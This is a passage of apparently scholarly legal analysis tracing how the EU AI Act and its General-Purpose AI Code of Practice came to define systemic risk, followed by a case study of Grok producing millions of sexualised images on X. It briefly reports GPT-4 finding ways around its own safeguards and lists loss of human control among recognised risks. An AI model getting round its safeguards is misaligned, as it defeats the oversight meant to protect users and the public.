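The next day the presidency issued paper ST 16097/23, another Council of the European Union *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that could seriously harm "products, capital and services and the society as a whole". Its phrase "with the potential to cause serious negative impact" resembles "with the potential to have serious negative consequences" in the EU's definition of financial systemic risk. The wording may come from banking law, but it is common, and negotiators later dropped it.

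The draft again linked systemic risk to the possibility that developers do not know or understand a model's outputs when they release it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act uses systemic risk as a proxy for uncertainty about these models rather than as a quantifiable category. The reasons given in October and November support this view.

A model could qualify under the draft mainly by having high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^26 training operations, or "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final trilogue began on 6 December. By the next day, negotiators had lowered the computation threshold to 10^25 and made the number of business users one criterion in an annex, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source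 emerges* (2023). They concluded the whole deal on 8 December.

| | October note | November paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | No figure | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
| 10,000 business users | Brings a widely used system under extra duties | Enough to classify a model | One criterion in Annex XIII |
| 45 million end users | Alternative to 10,000 business users | Absent | Absent; Annex XIII counts end users without a threshold |

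The wording of the reach test, originally a test for models, survived in the definition of systemic risk. This is why Article 3(65) refers, rather awkwardly, to a risk with a significant impact on the Union market "due to their reach". Kutterer, working from a leaked text of 7 December, summarised the definition as requiring both an impact through reach and actual or foreseeable negative effects. The final Act has "or" between the two. If Kutterer's summary is exact, reach became sufficient for a significant impact only after the political deal.

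Neither of the presidency's papers includes speed, chain reactions or irreversibility in its account of systemic risk. Recital 110 of the final Act gives the example of an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, but does not make chain reactions a condition.

### What the deal took from platform law

Kutterer wrote that the deal "leaned on" elements of the DSA and the DMA, and that its structure of basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for a few came from the DSA. A press report carried by Gulf News in October 2023 had already described the plan as similar to the DSA.

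The right to contest the classification came from the DMA. A platform that disputes its designation under the DSA has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did. Article 3 of the DMA lets a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it should exceptionally not be designated a gatekeeper, a platform that other businesses need in order to reach their customers. The November paper offers AI developers the same right in almost the same words. It does not cite the DMA here, but the similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

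The DMA's gatekeeper test uses 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users, the same numbers that the presidency put in brackets. The test also requires "a significant impact on the internal market". The November paper applied this phrase to models, and a slightly changed version remains in Article 3(65). So the market language in the AI Act's definition probably came from a law about competition between platforms, not from banking.

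The definition seems to have taken "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" from the DSA, which includes "actual or foreseeable negative effects" in its list of systemic risks. The definition of 28 November did not include the phrase, but the paper containing that definition repeated it in a draft recital about platforms, so the negotiators had access to it.

The only openly acknowledged borrowing is a minor one in the October note, which proposed a register of approved outside testers "building on the model of" the DSA's trusted flaggers. Platforms must give priority to trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content. The duty to use such testers had been dropped by 28 November.

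The November paper does not explain why the DMA's figure of 10,000 business users should also suit AI models. In the DMA, that many users is evidence that many firms depend on a platform, which can then dictate terms to them. For an AI model, the figure is supposed to show how widely a risk might spread.

Kutterer traces the computation threshold, which came from neither law, to research on AI governance, including a July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 operations as a possible level for dangerous capabilities. Negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range.

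### Three thresholds and what they miss

| Threshold | What it measures | Legal effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million monthly users (DSA) | The audience of one service | The Commission designates the platform | How serious the harm is, and a platform's importance within a small country |
| 10^25 training operations (AI Act) | The computing effort put into a model | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Safety work, efficient training and actual use |
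| 10,000 registered business users (Annex XIII) | A model's direct business customers | Presumption of a high impact on the market, as one factor in a Commission decision | The customers' own users, and what they use the model for |

The computation threshold has the advantage that a developer can estimate the figure before release, while nobody can count users until a product has some. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of parameters (a model's learned numbers) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text in its training data). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

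6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24,

which is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the result is 1.2 × 10^25, just above it. The model may be slightly better for the extra data, but it's hard to believe that it has become a different kind of danger.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper, objected that two models with the same training computation can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has cleaned the data and tested the model. Better algorithms, and training on the outputs of a larger model, can also give a small model capabilities that once needed far more computation. Google proposed testing models' performance instead, as crash tests do for cars, but conceded that such tests were "not commonly established". Google had an interest in lighter regulation, but Kutterer also expected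 a computation threshold to lose its usefulness over time.

Annex XIII offers a partial remedy. The Commission uses it to decide whether a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. It contains seven criteria:

1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the training data;
3. the computation used for training;
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
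5. benchmarks and evaluations, including of the model's autonomy;
6. reach, with the presumption at 10,000 business users;
7. the number of registered end users.

The criteria on the list are not weighted. Parameters, data and computation are closely related, as the approximation above shows, so a model that scores high on two of them will usually score high on the third.

Business users are also a poor guide to how many people a model affects. Suppose one model has 200 business customers, each with 300,000 users of its own. A fault in it could reach up to 60 million people, but the model is far below the threshold. Another has 10,000 registered developers, of whom 9,500 never release anything and 500 have 1,000 users each. It meets the threshold but reaches up to 500,000 people. Google added that a few users can matter more than many if they make decisions in critical sectors. The Basel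 Committee's measure of substitutability is meant to capture this for banks. Counting is harder still when developers can download a model and run it themselves. The October note had already recognised that such models would need a separate method.

### Across a platform and down the value chain

Hacker and colleagues describe risk as spreading horizontally under the DSA, among a platform's users, and vertically under the AI Act, from a model into the services built on it.

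A false rumour on a social network spreads horizontally as users share it with one another, and the recommender system may show it to many more. The platform can slow the spread by changing the recommender or removing the post. A security flaw in a general-purpose model spreads vertically, from the model to the products built on it. A bank's chatbot, a hospital's transcription tool and a school's tutoring app may all have the flaw from the day each organisation adopts the model. Because none of these organisations passed the flaw to the others, this is common exposure rather than contagion, in the terms used for banks.

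A platform's user count is a fair measure of horizontal spread, since its users are the potential audience. Measuring vertical spread requires knowing how many services use a model, how much depends on each service, and whether the services can switch to another model. Annex XIII counts only direct business customers and registered end users. The two kinds of spread can combine, as when a chatbot on a social network produces a false story and users then share it.

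### Recital 118 and the Digital Omnibus

When a very large platform or search engine embeds an AI model in its service, both the DSA and the AI Act apply. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. Because the platform or search engine already has to assess systemic risks under the DSA, "the corresponding obligations" of the AI Act are presumed to be fulfilled under the recital, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model. The November paper already contained this text almost word for word.

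If a search engine adds a chatbot, its DSA assessment should cover false answers about an election. It may well not cover the help the chatbot's model could give someone who privately asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, because that harm does not depend on anything spreading through the search engine. The exception would then apply, but only if somebody had looked for the risk.

Kutterer raised three concerns about the recital. It seems to assume that the platform developed the model and that the model has high-impact capabilities. It also overlooks smaller models that can cause systemic risks under the DSA but may fall outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues would accept the presumption only if platforms assessed the two sources of risk together, because a recommender system can spread one model's error to millions of people.

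In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Hacker and colleagues, recital 15 of the proposal went further in favour of the DSA by letting only the Commission's DSA team investigate combined services before any harm occurs.

The final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It extends the AI Office's authority to AI systems that are embedded in very large platforms or search engines, or are one themselves, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The AI Office is also solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. CADE's summary does not mention priority for DSA investigations. The Omnibus therefore did more to clarify who supervises these systems than how the two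 risk assessments should fit together. Both teams belong to the Commission, so they should at least be able to cooperate.

### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues consider it a conceptual error to link systemic risk to the most advanced models, since older and smaller models can also do widespread harm. They distinguish three readings of what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities.

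The narrowest reading treats a risk as a category, such as cyberattacks or disinformation. Hardly any category would qualify, because older models already pose most of these risks in some form. Kutterer had noticed this problem in OpenAI's 2023 list of risks from GPT-4. Most of them had already appeared in smaller models. The only newly observed risk was GPT-4's interaction with other systems, which let it find ways around its own safeguards.

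A broader reading is based on the level of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, and its yearly probability is 1 percent with help from older models and 4 percent with help from the newest. Expected deaths rise from 10 to 40 a year, so the additional risk is specific to the newest models. If the older models also raised the probability to 4 percent, the risk would no longer be specific to the newest, although expected deaths would still be 40.

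The broadest reading requires only that advanced models have the capability, even if other models have it too. The ability to write text would then qualify, so the definition could cover large-scale discrimination and false answers. Hacker and colleagues would like this result but reject the reading, because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to computation and benchmarks, and the Commission's guidelines also exclude generic abilities. They instead adopt the reading based on the level of risk, because it fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities.

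That conclusion seems legally correct, and the negotiating papers help explain the restriction. The presidency was worried about new capabilities that nobody yet understood, so it made sense to focus on the most advanced models. That focus makes less sense for well-understood harms that many models can cause.

### What counts as an impact on the Union market

Hacker and colleagues also object to the requirement of a significant impact on the Union market. Discrimination by widely used models can violate people's dignity without much measurable economic effect, and environmental damage also fits the wording poorly. The DSA has no such requirement, although the EU adopted both laws largely under the same treaty power to harmonise the internal market.

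One proposal is to read "Union market" broadly, as a space created by law that includes the protection of fundamental rights. Article 3(65) partly supports this reading, because it allows a market impact to result from negative effects on those rights. But proponents admit that the wording is not conclusive, since the provider or regulator must still show an impact on the market as well as the effect on rights.

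The drafting history partly supports them. In the November paper, a model had a significant impact on the market if many businesses used it, and nobody had to prove an economic loss. This suggests that the phrase originally referred to how widely a model was used. But the same paper defined systemic risk partly by harm to "products, capital and services", which is economic language. A court could use the history to support either reading, and would probably give more weight to the final text.

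### The case for a bright line

One can defend the restriction to advanced models on practical grounds. With a clear threshold, companies know in advance whether they have to comply, and the AI Office can concentrate on a few large developers. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* argued that imposing full duties on every foundation model developer would strengthen the companies already in the lead. Former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, quoted by Stanford CRFM (2023) during the negotiations, also favoured tiers so that competitors could emerge "without onerous restrictions".

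Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons for limiting who has duties, but object to including that limit in the definition of systemic risk. They would have the Act define the risk broadly and state separately which developers must deal with it. The DSA already works roughly like this. Small platforms can also spread election disinformation, but only platforms with at least 45 million users must assess that risk.

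The AI Act limits its scope twice, first by using a computation threshold to select developers and then by using the word "specific" to exclude some of the risks they would otherwise have to examine. The practical argument justifies the threshold, but it gives much weaker support for "specific", because requiring the same few companies to examine a wider range of risks would not bring any small developers under the law.

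## How the Code's drafters arrived at the criteria

The Code's drafters turned speed, chain reactions and irreversible harm into criteria for systemic risk in about five weeks, between their first draft in mid-November 2024 and their second on 19 December. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention any of the three, and the drafters did not cite financial regulation or the Digital Services Act (DSA) as a source for them. The closest identifiable sources are the AI Act itself and a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, and there are strong parallels in corporate and environmental risk management.

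### Eight neutral dimensions

Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, led the drafting. In their first version, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they named six risks that developers would have to treat as systemic: cyber offence, chemical to nuclear weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They then described the "nature" of systemic risks along eight dimensions, each with a few possible values:

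- origin: the model's capabilities or its distribution;
- actors: a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody in particular;
- intent: intentional or unintentional;
- novelty: with or without precedent;
- probability and severity: for instance, unlikely but grave;
- velocity: gradual, sudden or continuously changing;
- visibility: open or hidden;
- course of events: linear, recursive (with feedback loops), compound or cascading.

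The chairs presented the dimensions on this list as attributes that affect how a developer assesses and reduces a risk. No value on the list made a risk more systemic than another. The list does not include reversibility or scale, although the number of users appears elsewhere in the draft as a possible source of risk.

Suppose a model helps someone write a computer worm, and doctors who rely on AI slowly lose the ability to read scans. In the first draft's terms, the worm is sudden, open and cascading. The loss of skill is gradual and hidden, and it is recursive because less skilled doctors rely on AI even more. These labels might lead a developer to test before release whether the model can help write a worm, and to monitor hospitals for years afterwards, but they would not lead it to drop the risk of skill loss.

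Below the list, the chairs put a box of open questions for the public. The first was which criteria to use to decide whether a risk is systemic. So in November 2024 the chairs had published a list of six systemic risks, but no criteria beyond the Act's wording for identifying others.

### From description to criteria

The survey on the first draft received 354 responses. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which the European Commission dates to 19 December, answers the open question with three groups of considerations. Some come from Article 3(65). Others concern the nature of the risk: high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact. The rest are practical, such as whether a model provider can assess the risk at all.

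The drafters thus kept only the alarming end of two of the eight dimensions. They turned "sudden" into high velocity and combined "compound" and "cascading" into one criterion. Irreversibility was new, and asymmetric impact was mostly new, though the earlier dimension on actors may have suggested it. Under this version, the worm has several features that point towards a systemic risk, while the doctors' loss of skill has perhaps one, if it is hard to reverse.

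The chairs gave little explanation. They wrote that their main change to this part was to include the considerations they had used to create the taxonomy (the classification of risks). Taken literally, this suggests that they already had working criteria in November and published them a month later. But they may instead have written the criteria to fit a list they already had. The list barely changed between the drafts, except that the automation of AI research became part of "loss of human oversight".

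The criteria fit some of the listed risks much better than others. An engineered pandemic would be fast, cascading and irreversible, and a handful of people could start it. Large-scale discrimination was also on the list, but it usually builds up through thousands of ordinary decisions about loans or jobs. Its inclusion suggests that the drafters did not rely mainly on these four criteria.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) offers another explanation for the list. Hugging Face runs a large platform for sharing AI models and took part in the drafting. In its reply to the first draft, the company noted that several large developers had published safety policies on these topics, so they would probably agree more readily to a code that covered them. It thought this focus disadvantaged smaller developers and drew attention away from risks with better evidence. Hugging Face has an interest here,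 since many of the small and open-source developers it speaks for would find such rules costly. But the chairs did add "industry best practice" to their stated influences in the second draft.

Some changes of wording may not mean much. The chairs had three weeks between the deadline for comments and the second draft, and they warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they hadn't got to them yet.

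| Criterion | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of users, as a source of risk | Significant impact, through reach or negative effects | Large-scale negative effects | Propagation at scale is essential; reach contributes |
| Velocity | Gradual, sudden or changing | Harm may outpace mitigations and decision-making | Adds "defenses" | Risk may outpace mitigations |
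| Cascading | One of four courses of events | Events may pass through several layers of systems or society | Almost unchanged | May trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions |
| Irreversibility | Absent | Harm is impossible or very difficult to reverse | Almost unchanged | Lasting changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort to undo |

### How the criteria lost rank

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) came out on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It merged the legal and other considerations into a single unranked list of six, which put velocity, cascading and irreversibility beside "specific to advanced capabilities" and "significant impact". Those first three criteria never had a higher standing than in this draft. The six were not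 fully equal, however, because a separate measure still required any additional risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

In the final text, the considerations became contributing characteristics, below three essential ones taken from the Act. An AI Office note in the second draft suggests why. The Office wrote that "systemic risk" is a fundamental concept in the Act, and that every provider must apply it in the same way, whether or not it has signed the Code. Some of the considerations might therefore belong in official guidelines instead. The final text's two tiers avoid giving signatories a different definition from other providers.

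By contrast, neither the second nor the third draft lists propagation at scale among its considerations, although both quote Article 3(65) in full. The third draft reduces "significant impact" to harm with large-scale negative effects and does not mention the Union market in that passage. Propagation at scale now has the highest rank, but it was the last criterion to become a separate item, becoming one only in the final text.

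The final wording is closer to the statute but not much clearer. In a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, the legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis criticises the Act for using terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" side by side. A reader may confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects, and he asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. The drafters avoided contradicting the Act's definition by returning to its wording, but this brought the ambiguity back into the Code.

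### What the drafters removed

The second draft's practical considerations would have limited the list of risks considerably. A risk was a better candidate if major international frameworks already recognised it, if model providers could meaningfully assess it, and if somebody had shown how to assess at least parts of it. Methods did not have to exist yet, as long as someone could reasonably develop them. The drafters also accepted that providers might be able to assess some risks they could not reduce.

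A sensible argument for such conditions is that if a company cannot measure a risk, a duty to assess it may produce little more than a long document. Hugging Face had complained that manipulation depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate it properly by examining the model alone. The drafters kept manipulation on the list anyway, so they either disagreed or did not apply the condition strictly.

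The practical considerations also conflicted with a new recital in the same draft, in which signatories recognised the importance of the precautionary principle, especially for risks that the available scientific data do not yet allow anyone to assess completely. A new and poorly understood danger is the standard case for precaution, but it would rate poorly on recognition, assessability and established practice. In the third draft, the chairs kept the recital and removed the considerations, explaining that these might change over time and depend on each signatory's circumstances. They didn't mention the conflict with precaution, but the removal resolved it.

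The Code also lost a passage that matters more for the comparison with banking. The second draft listed, among additional risks to consider, "single points of failures" that arise when a whole system relies on only a few models. Banks face the same kind of danger, known as common exposure, when they all hold the same bonds. Before that draft, Hugging Face had asked for the Code to cover something similar, failures from the widespread deployment of AI, which it compared to the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024. The passage may or may not have been a response to this request.

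The passage was gone by March, and the chairs' summary of changes does not explain why. The third draft still mentions critical infrastructure and major accidents, and the final text adds the concentration of power. None of these quite covers the case where thousands of organisations depend on one model and it stops working. Perhaps the drafters thought that a single provider could not assess a whole market's dependence, since it does not know which of its customers have a second supplier. Or they may have doubted that an outage is specific to high-impact capabilities. Either would be a reasonable ground for leaving the risk to someone else, but the Code does not say who that should be.

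The chairs also removed discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess. They wrote that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but considered other laws better suited to addressing them. In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face still objected to the selected risks.

The drafters made a smaller cut to the velocity criterion. The second and third drafts said that harm could outpace "decision-making systems" as well as mitigations, but the final text mentions only mitigations. The earlier wording covered events that move faster than a government or a company's board can decide what to do, as American officials found when Silicon Valley Bank failed. An assessor can still treat a late decision as a failed mitigation, but the Code no longer mentions the institutions that have to decide.

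### The sources the drafters named

All three drafts begin with a general list of influences, which includes the literature on AI governance, international approaches and the expertise of the working groups' members. Only the first two also mention EU codes of practice. Their example is the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary code for online platforms that later became part of the DSA's framework. This is the closest the drafts come to acknowledging an influence from platform regulation. But the chairs were listing influences on the whole Code, including its rules on copyright and transparency. The Disinformation Code may have influenced the AI Code's format more than its criteria, since both are divided into commitments and measures.

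The first draft cited the DSA, by its official number, in the copyright chapter for the definition of an online search engine. In the third draft, the DSA was one of the laws that the chairs considered better suited to some of the risks they had dropped. They did not present it as a model for judging which risks are systemic.

Finance appears only as something that AI might damage. The first two drafts mention "economic stability" among the interests at risk, and the third mentions "financial system stability". The corresponding example in the final text, as Zacherl reproduces it, is "economic security". None of these passages refers to how banking supervisors assess systemic risk.

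The drafters gave their most specific references for the second draft's condition that international frameworks recognise a risk. They listed four examples, all about AI: the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the interim international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body, and a paper on future AI risks by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The drafters used these as evidence that a risk was widely recognised and did not cite them for velocity or irreversibility.

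### Chain reactions and the G7

The wording of the cascading criterion can be traced from document to document. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 countries published in October 2023, lists risks that developers should test for. The last risk listed is that an event "could lead to a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" that might affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

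Recital 110 of the AI Act repeats this sentence almost word for word. It also repeats most of the G7's other examples, such as self-replicating models and lower barriers to making weapons, and attributes them to "international approaches". The EU takes part in the G7, so its officials knew the text well. The borrowing is documented, although the recital does not name the Hiroshima code.

The Code's drafters then referred to Recital 110 as they worked. The first draft explains "cascading" as "chain reactions", and the final text uses the same expression in its definition of the criterion. The third draft and the final text both list Recital 110 as a legal reference at the start of the appendix on systemic risks. The reference covers the whole appendix, so it does not prove that the line on cascading came from the recital. Still, no other source for any of the three added criteria is supported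 by as much evidence.

The criteria can be traced back no further than the G7, whose example of a chain reaction involves a city. That sounds more like a failure of electricity or water, or an industrial accident, than a banking crisis, which is unlikely to be measured by city. The G7's members may still have had finance in mind, as Kaufman and Scott had applied the idea of chain reactions to banks twenty years before.

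By then, "systemic risk" had also been used outside finance for two decades. In a 2003 report on emerging risks, the OECD used the term for threats to the systems society depends on, such as health care, transport, energy and telecommunications. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based body that studies how societies manage risk, later worked on risks that spread through many kinds of interconnected systems. An AI policy expert in 2024 could easily have learned to think about cascading risks from work outside finance.

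### "Speed of onset"

Corporate risk managers have used velocity as a criterion for years. In a 2012 paper on risk assessment, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), an American group whose guidance many large companies follow, recommended that companies rate the "speed of onset" of a risk as well as its likelihood and impact. Speed of onset is how soon a company feels the effects of an event. A warehouse fire would rate high, and a gradual change in customers' tastes would rate low.

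COSO's 2017 framework is even closer to the Code. Under it, a company ranking its risks can consider velocity (how fast a risk affects the organisation), persistence (how long the effects last) and recovery (how well the company can return to an acceptable state). Velocity in this sense is nearly what "high velocity" means in the Code. The Code's final wording on irreversibility, about persistent changes that take great effort to remedy, resembles persistence and recovery together.

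Corporate risk management is a likelier source for the Code's "velocity" than the DSA or the Lamfalussy Report. COSO's term matches the Code's in both word and meaning, while the DSA's "rapid" and the Lamfalussy Report's "suddenly" do not. Experts with industry experience also tend to know such vocabulary. But no draft cites COSO, and "velocity" is a common word in risk management.

The fit with AI is less obvious. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) screened 1,781 documents, analysed 86 on the large-scale risks of AI, and concluded that these risks tend to be "cumulative rather than sudden events". If so, high velocity describes an important minority of cases and could draw attention away from slow ones. But the paper recorded what academics had written without judging how plausible each risk was, so its result is better evidence about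 the literature than about future disasters. The more drastic scenarios on the Code's list may develop faster than the average risk in those documents.

### Several possible sources for irreversibility

Environmental law has linked uncertainty with irreversible harm since at least 1992. Under the Rio Declaration of that year, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The idea is that governments can wait for better evidence if a mistake can be corrected later, but not if the damage would be permanent, such as the extinction of a species.

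The second draft introduced both irreversibility and the precautionary recital. The recital cites Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the environment. This citation is documentary evidence that the drafters used environmental law for the precautionary principle, but there is no such evidence that they also took irreversibility from it. Article 191 does not mention irreversible harm, and the recital concerns missing data and the forecasting of trends. The third draft kept the Treaty reference. The final text dropped it but left the substance of the recital largely unchanged.

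Environmental researchers had also made reversibility a formal criterion. The IRGC's 2005 framework lists it among the features for judging a risk, along with how widely the damage spreads and how long it persists. It also lists a "delay effect", for harm that appears long after its cause. People who worried about asbestos or the ozone layer feared that such harm would stay hidden until it was too late to prevent. This is almost the opposite of velocity, since the Code's drafters feared harm that arrives before anyone can react. Regulators can fail to stop either kind, but the Code has a criterion only for fast harm. The first draft's dimension of visibility would have partly covered delayed harm.

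The drafters could have taken reversibility from the AI Act rather than from environmental policy, because the Act already uses it in two other places. Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses of AI to the list of high-risk systems, and requires it to consider whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. A version of this factor was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, before anyone applied the concept of systemic risk to AI models. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident partly as "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The Code's Measure 9.3, on how quickly providers report incidents, repeats that phrase exactly, so the drafters certainly took irreversibility from the Act there. Appendix 1.2 may have a different source, but the drafters clearly knew the idea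 from the Act.

Another possible source is the AI literature. Uuk and colleagues published their review on 22 November 2024, six days before comments on the first draft were due, and hoped it would help with the Code's taxonomy. One of their 13 categories is "irreversible change", meaning deep social changes that "may be difficult or impossible to reverse". The third draft lists the criterion as "Difficult or impossible to reverse". The timing and wording fit, though the phrase is common. The ideas also differ somewhat, since irreversible change is a separate type of risk in the review, while irreversibility in the Code is a feature that any risk might have. Uuk and colleagues also noted that their use of "systemic risk" differs from the usual one in finance.

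OpenAI took a similar approach in April 2025, when it revised its internal safety policy and listed five criteria for the risks it would track most closely. One was that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", which combines velocity and irreversibility. The policy appeared four months after the Code's second draft, so it cannot be the origin of the Code's criteria. OpenAI may have taken the idea from the drafts, or OpenAI and the drafters may both have drawn on the same discussions among AI safety researchers.

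### Grading the links

A link counts as documented borrowing here if the drafters or lawmakers acknowledged the source, or if they copied text too distinctive to be a coincidence. The Settlement Finality Directive, for example, credits the Lamfalussy Report. A link counts as similar wording if the two texts express the same idea in similar terms but there is no evidence that one came from the other. It counts as an analogy if the resemblance is only in function.

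| Criterion | Link to finance | Link to the DSA | Closest other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Analogy | Similar wording, through the AI Act | Article 3(65), documented |
| Velocity | Analogy | Analogy | COSO, similar wording |
| Cascading | Similar wording | Weak analogy | Recital 110 and the G7 code, nearly documented |
| Irreversibility | Weak analogy | Similar wording | Article 7 of the AI Act, similar wording |

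The scale criterion comes partly from platform law. In 2023, the AI Act's negotiators reused language about negative effects from the Digital Services Act and about market impact from the Digital Markets Act. The Code's drafters simply cited the resulting text. In another paper, summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *AI Act and DSA*, Karathanasis stresses that the concepts still differ, since only the AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's own capabilities.

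The grade for velocity under the DSA could arguably be higher, because Article 34 makes rapid spread a binding part of the assessment. The wording is close ("rapid" in the DSA, "rapidly" in the Code), but it applies to different things, and the DSA has no counterpart to the range from gradual to sudden in the Code's first draft.

Irreversibility is the criterion most likely to have come from the DSA, because the Code's wording is so close to Recital 79. The drafters could plausibly have picked up the idea through the AI Office, which gave the chairs legal advice and organisational support and belongs to the same Commission department that enforces the DSA against platforms. But Article 7 of the AI Act, the law they were interpreting, contains a similar idea, and they cited neither Recital 79 nor Article 7 for this criterion.

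The grade for finance on cascading is generous. Economists wrote about chain reactions among banks long before the G7 wrote about them in cities, and the financial literature explains the mechanism better than any of the AI documents. It therefore helps in understanding the criterion, whether or not the drafters had read it.

Some evidence is unavailable. The chairs counted 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, and they also met providers and national officials. Any of these people could have suggested a criterion from banking supervision or from Recital 79. Hugging Face published its comments, but many others did not. A single submission that proposed irreversibility in November 2024 and cited the DSA would change the grade.

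## Grok's sexualised images on X

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks. Many showed real women who had not consented, and some showed children. An AI model made the images and a very large online platform published them, so the case falls partly under the AI Act and partly under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

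### The surge and X's restrictions

Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, which had used the chatbot in its service since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter someone's photo, and the account posted the result publicly.

In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to undress people in photos or put them in sexual poses. Requests rose sharply after Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. For the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

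On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it stopped everyone, including paying users, from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website.

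### How many images

Three groups examined large samples of Grok's images. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, published first, with *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample and scaled the result up to all of Grok's images on X.

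| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images; 81% of these showed women |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or 3 million out of 4.6 million |

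The three results are similar when only images of women are counted. If 81 percent of the images in AI Forensics' 53 percent showed women, they made up about 43 percent of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41 percent. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's total included almost two million images of women, also a little over 40 percent of all the images. The agreement is reassuring, although all three groups used AI models for at least part of the work and may share some errors.

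CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls 23,000 a minimum and describes the images as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's category was broader because it included people in swimwear, so someone would have to check each image against the legal definition.

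These percentages also don't measure how many people Grok's users harmed. CCDH did not assess consent, some people may have altered their own photos, and one victim may appear in many images. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, tried to count only non-consensual images and found about one a minute in the images it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's estimate, which doesn't exclude images made with consent, averages 190 sexualised images a minute over the whole surge, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

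### The model's part and the platform's part

Grok turned a photo and a short request into a realistic picture, and its safeguards were too weak to prevent abuse. X provided an audience, photos of its users and an account that published the results automatically. Comparing Grok on X with other tools and services helps to separate Grok's contribution to the abuse from X's.

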